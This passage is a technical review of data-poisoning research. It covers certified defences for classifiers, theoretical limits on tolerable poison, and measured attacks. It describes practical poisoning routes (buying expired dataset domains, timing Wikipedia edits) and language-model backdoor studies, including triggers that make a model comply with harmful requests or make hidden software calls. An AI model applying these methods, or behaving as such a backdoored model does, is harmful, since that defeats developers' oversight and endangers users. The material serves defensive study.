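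With more than two classes, ScaLabelCert gives only upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of label flips needed to change a base classifier's vote, though the certificates from the two bounds are nearly identical. Because a lower bound is enough for a valid guarantee, EnsembleCert can use any certificate for the base classifiers, including one from label smoothing.

Splitting the data into more parts gives each classifier fewer labels to learn from, so fewer flips are needed to change its prediction. Once a single flip can change the relevant classifiers' predictions, EnsembleCert certifies no more flips than can be certified from the votes alone. On CIFAR-10, with kernel regression at λ = 100, it certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues summarise this as up to 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the parts, and question whether strong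 guarantees require splitting the data so heavily. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

These comparisons all use the same learner, which suits small numbers of parts. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts, and the trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. Levine and Feizi's vote, with a different learner on the same image features, had already reached medians of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200. Their medians cover all test images, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only the correctly classified ones, which inflates the newer figures by comparison. EnsembleCert can spare a defender from training hundreds of models, but these results do not set a new record for the radius.

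Leaving out misclassified images also hides any loss of clean accuracy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues give no numerical clean accuracy for the result with 219 flips. For SVMs with a small *C*, they plot accuracy, call it competitive, and acknowledge that a larger *C* may give higher accuracy. A defender would need the clean accuracy of the model behind the 219-flip result to compare it with Levine and Feizi's ensemble, which had 89.02% clean accuracy.

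Some single models did better than ensembles of the same learner. The SVM trained on all of CIFAR-10 had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while a black-box vote among 1,000 classifiers cannot certify more than 500 flips. On MNIST-1-7, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble of these models had none.

### How much the infinite width matters

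The certificates are exact for the kernel machine, but real networks have finite width. If the narrowest layer has *w* units, the network's output differs from the kernel machine's by at most a constant times (ln *w*)/√*w*, with a probability that approaches 1 as *w* grows. Widening that layer from a thousand units to a million reduces the bound only by a factor of about 16. Without a value for the constant, a defender cannot tell whether a particular network is wide enough for the certificates to hold, and predictions with scores near the boundary are the most doubtful.

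A defender can avoid the problem by using the kernel machine itself as the classifier. For CIFAR-10, the defender would lose little, because the network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computes a linear function of SimCLR features. The result is good evidence about linear classifiers on trustworthy features but not about deep networks that learn their own features from poisoned data.

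### Abstract Gradient Training: enclosing every possible model

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, follow an ordinary network of finite width through its training steps. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value poisoned training could give it:

1. Start from the known initial parameters, so that each interval contains one value.
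2. For each example in the next batch, bound its gradient over all parameter values in the current intervals, both for the original example and for any version the attacker could substitute.
3. For each parameter, add up the bounds as if the attacker had changed the *n* examples in the batch that affect that parameter most.
4. Move both ends of each interval by the largest possible step, and go on to the next batch.

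After training, a prediction is safe if the predicted class has the highest score for every combination of parameters inside the intervals. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also cap the size of each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could widen the intervals without limit.

The method works for any model trained with gradients, and usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. However, the intervals can grow much faster than the true range of outcomes. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and each training step subtracts 0.1 × (θ − 5). If earlier poisoning has left θ somewhere between 4 and 6, a clean step brings it to between 4.1 and 5.9, because it moves every possible value towards 5. Interval arithmetic treats the θ in the gradient as if it could differ from the θ being updated. It therefore combines the lowest parameter with the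 largest downward step and the highest with the largest upward step, which gives 3.9 to 6.1. After ten steps, the true range is 0.7 wide, while the interval is 5.2 wide.

Step 3 loosens the bounds further, because it lets the attacker poison different examples for each parameter, which no real attack can do. The bounds also weaken rapidly as the network gets deeper. They are weaker still with several classes, because intervals describe the usual multi-class loss poorly. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches and fewer passes through the data than developers would normally choose. However, AGT covers a stronger attacker than most certificates do, because *n* limits the poisoned examples in each batch instead of in the whole training set.

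Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with earlier certificates against label flips on MNIST, after reducing each image to 32 features. AGT beat Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothing only at small numbers of flips, and never beat Levine and Feizi's vote among 3,000 networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues later found that ScaLabelCert certified far more than AGT on CIFAR-10, even though AGT had to track only a linear layer over two passes through the data.

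AGT worked better when applied to only the last stage of training on a two-class problem. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the final layer of a retinal scan classifier in batches of 6,000. Half the scans in each batch showed drusen, deposits under the retina that were absent from the earlier training data. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans per batch. This guarantee holds only if the earlier training was clean. *Abstract Gradient Training* extends the approach to differential privacy and to unlearning, the removal of a training example's influence from a model.

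### Putting training into an integer programme

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) obtains tighter bounds than interval arithmetic by calculating each training step exactly. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden units receive the same two inputs. Interval arithmetic treats the units as unrelated and puts the network's output between −4 and 2, while MIBP-Cert's mixed-integer programme gives an upper bound of 0. Between steps, MIBP-Cert keeps only a separate interval for each parameter. It solves two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, one for each end of the interval, which limits it to small models. Lorenz and colleagues report more stable bounds than interval methods give, and higher certified accuracy when the attacker can make large changes.

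*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the remaining slack in the bound by encoding the attack, every training step and the final test in one programme. Each solution the solver finds is a working attack, and its relaxations give a limit that no attack can exceed. The certificate is exact when the strongest attack found reaches that limit. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid guarantee.

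The experiments used linear models and 80 to 320 training examples. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training examples, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only for budgets of up to five flips. For about four flips or fewer, the researchers can find the worst attack by retraining on every possible set of flips, about four million in all, so the integer programme extended the exact answers by roughly one flip. Its inexact bounds were still useful at larger budgets, because the interval-based methods could not guarantee any test accuracy in these experiments. The proof applies to only one random seed and one order of the data.

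| Method | Model class | Exactness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelCert | Kernel SVMs, infinitely wide networks | Exact | 20–40 labels in two-class experiments |
| ScaLabelCert | SVMs with small *C*, kernel regression, infinitely wide networks | Exact | 50,000 labels with an SVM |
| EnsembleCert | Votes among classifiers with their own certificates | Nearly exact with ScaLabelCert | 50,000 labels in 10 to 1,000 parts |
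| AGT | Any model trained with gradients | Loose, especially over many steps | MNIST, and fine-tuning of larger networks |
| MIBP-Cert | Small networks trained with gradients | Exact within a step, loose between steps | Two optimisation problems per parameter and step |
| Single programme for all of training | Linear models in the experiments | Exact if the solver finishes | 80–320 training examples |

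The first three methods, as tested, certify only against label flips, while the last three can also cover altered features. EnsembleCert's vote calculation would work for altered features too, but it would require knowing how much alteration it takes to change each classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that nobody yet has an efficient way to calculate this at scale.

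## How much poison a learner can survive and how much an attacker can place (2022–2026)

A better defence might withstand many more changes than existing certificates guarantee, and an attacker might be unable to make that many. Since 2022, theorists have looked for the most poison any defence could tolerate, and security researchers have measured how much an attacker can place in real training data.

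### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that the amount of poison a learner can tolerate depends on how much clean data the task requires. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs at least *n* clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence with *N* training examples can tolerate more than a constant times *N*/*n* insertions and deletions. They assume the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data.

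The formal version of the conjecture concerns one test input at a time. It defines *n* as the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner gives the input's most likely class with at least a fixed probability, such as 75%. The conjecture is that an attacker who makes on the order of *N*/*n* changes on average can reduce any learner's chance of giving that answer to that of a random guess among the classes.

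Suppose, as in the newsletter example from malicious noise, that two possible rules differ only in how they label a newsletter, which now makes up one email in 500. A learner needs about 500 emails before it is likely to see an issue and find out which rule is true. Among 50,000 training emails, about 100 are issues of the newsletter. If the attacker flips the labels on 50 of them, the training set looks the same under both rules and every learner has to guess. Each flip counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the attacker makes 100 changes, which equals *N*/*n*.

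Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the partition-and-vote defence, comes within a factor of two of this limit. With 100 parts of 500 emails, about 63 parts contain at least one issue, provided the issues differ enough for the hash to scatter them. The classifiers trained on those parts vote correctly, and about half of the other 37 are right by chance. The resulting vote of about 82 to 18 certifies the prediction against at least 31 label flips if the hash does not depend on the labels.

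The certified radius is about half the winner's lead among the *N*/*n* classifiers. With *N* = 50,000 and *n* = 500, there are 100 classifiers, so the radius is at most 50, even for a unanimous vote. Wang and colleagues conclude that, if the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. They do not know the constant, so the threshold of 100 in this example is only accurate to an order of magnitude.

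### Proved cases, and a problem with noisy labels

Wang and colleagues report proofs for three kinds of task. In bijection uncovering, the inputs already fall into *k* clusters, and the learner only has to match each cluster to its label. This takes on the order of *k* clean examples, and on the order of *N*/*k* changes defeat any learner. Levine and Feizi's experiment on MNIST-1-7 with one label per part was close to this case with *k* = 2. In instance memorisation, *m* inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner must see each one to know its label, and *m* takes the place of *k*. In the Gaussian case, each of *k* classes follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

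The proofs exclude learners that favour particular labels regardless of the training data. For example, a filter that calls every email legitimate withstands any amount of poison because it learns nothing from its training data.

The Gaussian proof is less complete than the others. It shows that a learner needs at least on the order of *k*/Δ examples and that on the order of *N*Δ/*k* changes are enough for the attacker, where Δ is small if the test input is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own. But for inputs near the boundary, a learner can need far more than *k*/Δ examples. *N*/*n* is then much smaller than the number of changes in the proof, so the two bounds no longer match.

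Noisy labels cause the same problem. Suppose people mark a certain newsletter as spam 51% of the time. A learner needs about 1,100 of these labels to have a 75% chance of identifying "spam" as the more common label. With 50,000 labels, *N*/*n* is about 45. But a learner that counts all the labels finds about 25,500 for spam and 24,500 against, so the attacker has to flip 500 to produce a tie. The ratio between 500 and 45 grows as the split gets closer to even, so no single constant can make the conjecture true for every task. The conjecture is more reliable when the right label is nearly certain.

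To test whether learners that need less data make DPA stronger, Wang and colleagues trained its base classifiers with stronger random alterations of the images. On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers needed only half the data to be about as accurate as the old ones. The defender could then double the number of parts, which roughly doubled the certified radius at similar certified accuracy. On traffic signs, the radius more than tripled. The researchers credit the altered images alone, but they also made three to five times as many passes through the data, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Any of these changes could have contributed.

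### Optimal learning against a targeted attacker

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a share η of the training examples. They proved that if a class of rules contains one that makes no mistakes, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to *dη*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For a linear classifier with *p* features, it is *p* + 1.

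Bshouty and colleagues' limit of 2η does not contain *d*, because their adversary does not know which input will be tested. Suppose ten newsletters with unrelated labels each make up 0.2% of email, and an attacker can change 0.1% of the training set, enough to flip half the labels on one newsletter. An attacker who must choose the newsletter in advance puts 0.2% of email at risk. If the attacker knows the test message, they can target whichever newsletter it belongs to, so all ten are at risk, or 2% of email.

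The optimal learner again splits the data into parts, about 7η*N* of them, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. For *N* = 50,000 and η = 0.1%, the attacker replaces 50 examples and the learner uses 350 parts of about 143 examples each. At most 50 classifiers are trained on poisoned data, so a wrong majority requires at least 125 wrong votes from classifiers trained on clean data. With a suitable learner, each clean classifier errs on at most about *d*/143 of inputs on average. At least 125 of them can therefore be wrong together on at most 350/125 = 2.8 times that share of inputs, which is about 0.02*d*, or 20*dη*.

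This guarantee is loose, and Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds. For a linear classifier on the 2,048 features of Dogfish, *d* is 2,049, so *dη* exceeds 100% at η = 0.1%. Like the older limits, the theorem describes the worst-case distribution, and real data can be much easier.

The result agrees with the Lethal Dose Conjecture when some rule makes no errors. Under the conjecture, a learner that needs *n* clean examples can tolerate a poisoned share of about 1/*n*. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of *d*/ε clean examples, so the tolerated share is about ε/*d*. If the poisoned share is *η*, the error is therefore about *dη*.

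When even the best rule makes mistakes, a deterministic learner can fail badly. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often. The best rule is wrong half the time. The number of heads is almost always within 150 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can make the learner wrong nearly every time by changing about 150 past tosses, or 1.5% of the data. With a million tosses, 0.15% is enough. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force at least about twice the best rule's error.

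*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomised learners avoid this failure. The paper's learner picks a rule at random, giving exponentially less weight to rules that make more training errors, a technique from differential privacy. When heads and tails are nearly equal, its chance of predicting heads changes gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Its error exceeds the best rule's by at most on the order of √(*dη*), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee much less. At *d* = 1 and η = 1%, √(*dη*) is 10%, while *dη* is 1%. Chornomaz and colleagues also proved that a randomised learner can keep its guarantee even when the attacker sees its random numbers.

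### Clean accuracy and rare inputs

These results help explain why robustness lowers clean accuracy. To withstand 250 changes in a training set of 50,000, a defender who uses voting must split the data into at least 500 parts, so each classifier learns from only about 100 examples. Ten times as much data would let the defender withstand ten times as many changes, but the tolerated share would stay the same. That share rises only if the learner needs fewer examples, for instance because it starts with features from a trusted source.

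The amount of poison a learner can tolerate also varies between inputs. Wang and colleagues expect a handwritten 1 to tolerate more than a 6, 8 or 9, because learners need fewer examples to recognise it. If only five of 50,000 training examples are informative about an input, flipping three of their labels leaves the two correct ones outnumbered. No defence can then recover the right answer from those labels alone, and average accuracy hardly reflects such cases.

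The conjecture may be too pessimistic about the average error. Suya and colleagues object that it treats each test input separately, although poison that changes one prediction may not affect another.

### Buying part of a web dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get poison into a large dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which images developers receive from it.

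In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images, for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000. The attacker cannot change the captions, but putting a picture of a dog under a caption about a cat works much like a false label.

To measure the effect, Carlini and colleagues looked for suitable captions in LAION-400M whose domains would cost $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, or 0.00025% of it. They then trained a model that matches images with text, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with class names. In 60% of cases, the attack made the model assign the targeted image to the class they wanted. In a second test, 1,000 images made a safety filter flag a chosen image as not safe for work more than 90% of the time.

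They also bought several expired domains and logged requests without serving any images. An attacker could have poisoned all of the more than 800 dataset downloads that reached these domains.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain matched, but its owner was a speculator who served advertisements. A sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M contained nothing that looked malicious. The evidence is good for CC3M, because they had the original images, and weaker for LAION-400M, because they checked only some of the domains with modified images.

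Maintainers can block the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image so that the download software discards any image that has changed. Six datasets adopted this check after the researchers warned their maintainers. The check removes a lot of data even when nobody attacks, because just resizing an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

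An attacker can also poison Wikipedia data by timing edits to the periodic snapshots that developers train on. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker can usually predict when the snapshot will reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before that time stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they note that bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure. If editors had a day instead of five minutes to correct a snapshot, the share of reverted edits kept out of it would rise from 50% to 90%.

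### Labels from users, workers and devices

People who supply labels have more direct access, but how many labels each person controls depends on how the developer collects them. Users of a shared spam filter control only the labels on messages they report, unless they open many accounts. A crowdworker who labelled 1% of CIFAR-10 could flip 500 labels, more than Levine and Feizi's highest median certificate of 392 flips for that dataset. If the developer divided the work equally among 1,000 people, each could flip only 50.

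In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only parameter updates to the operator, who therefore cannot inspect the labels. A malicious participant does not need false labels, because the device can send an update that no real examples would produce. A certificate based on the number of poisoned examples does not cover this attack.

### The 250-document study

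*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of a language model's training data, which would make attacks harder as training sets grow. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and some of the smaller models got half or double that. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

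The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. When the models were trained on the standard amount of text, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore needed between 100 and 250 documents, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

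One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it adds no evidence against the backdoor. These models had no defence, so the result does not contradict the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that the best possible defence can tolerate more poison as the dataset grows.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. This attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the dataset's size, since lowering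 it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number required from 20 to 90.

The Llama experiment does not show whether adding more harmful requests followed by refusals would have weakened the backdoor. These examples oppose the poison most directly, but the researchers always used the same number of them as poisoned examples. Nearly all the extra clean examples were harmless instructions.

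Later training can also weaken the attack. When the researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training reduced it to almost zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples directly opposed the attacker's chosen behaviour, which a real defender might not know.

All these attacks plant backdoors in models that generate text, so they provide little evidence about classifiers. None of them flipped labels in a classifier's training set or targeted inputs without a trigger. For indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers, the poisoned share of the data matters, since Lu and colleagues found that a constant 3% of poison did less harm in larger training sets. Carlini and colleagues' test with 1,000 images is more relevant to targeted attacks on classifiers, but it used only one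 dataset.

### Other behaviours need more poison

Anthropic describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The results in *SilentCall* (2026) suggest that this restriction matters. The paper reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a four-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to outside software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no attack with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, though near that number it depended on the random seed.

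*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex backdoor in another model of that size, trained on 100 billion tokens. A prompt counted as a success if the trigger worked in at least one of 32 attempts. After all later stages of training, the backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and 0.8% with 50,000. It succeeded on 20% when the amount of poison was ten times larger still, a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Each setting was run only once and the corpus size never changed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. It does show that 250 documents is not a general threshold for language models.

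### Reported attempts

The 250-document result came from experiments that placed the documents directly in the training data of models with up to 13 billion parameters. A real attacker who posted documents online would also need the developer to collect them and keep them after filtering. Press accounts have overstated the result. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* says that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size.

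ExecutiveGov also reports that the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, has tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda, and that popular chatbots cite its sites. A chatbot can find a site through a web search while answering, so a citation does not prove that the propaganda influenced the chatbot's training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading material and artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade. These reports are evidence that people try to poison models, but not that they have succeeded.

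### Attack counts and certified radii

The table compares certificates from partitioned voting with the amounts of poison in the studies of web data and language models.

| Result | Training set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best median certificate | 60,000 images | 509 insertions or deletions | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10, best median certificate | 50,000 images | 9 insertions or deletions | 0.018% |
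| ImageNet, highest possible certificate with 16 parts | 1.28 million images | 8 insertions or deletions | 0.0006% |
| LAION-400M, images an attacker could control for $60 | 408 million images | About 41,000 images | 0.01% |
| LAION-400M, targeted attack with 60% success | 408 million images | 1,000 images | 0.00025% |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters, gibberish backdoor | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens |

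An attacker can more easily exceed a certificate that covers a smaller share of the data. An attacker who could buy 0.01% of a dataset the size of ImageNet would have 128 images. Replacing them would take 256 insertions and deletions, 32 times the highest possible certificate with 16 parts.

The comparison is unfair to the defences in one respect, because the attack experiments report amounts of poison that succeeded against undefended models, while the certificate of nine changes on CIFAR-10 does not imply that an attack with ten would succeed.

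The units also differ, because a language model learns to predict every token in a document, while an image in a classifier's training set has a single label. One poisoned document contains hundreds of gibberish tokens to learn from, and the 250 documents together contain roughly 160,000.

Partitioning the training data could in principle certify a language model's next-token prediction against 250 inserted documents, but it would need at least 500 parts. If the largest model's 260 billion tokens were split this way, each part would have 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.
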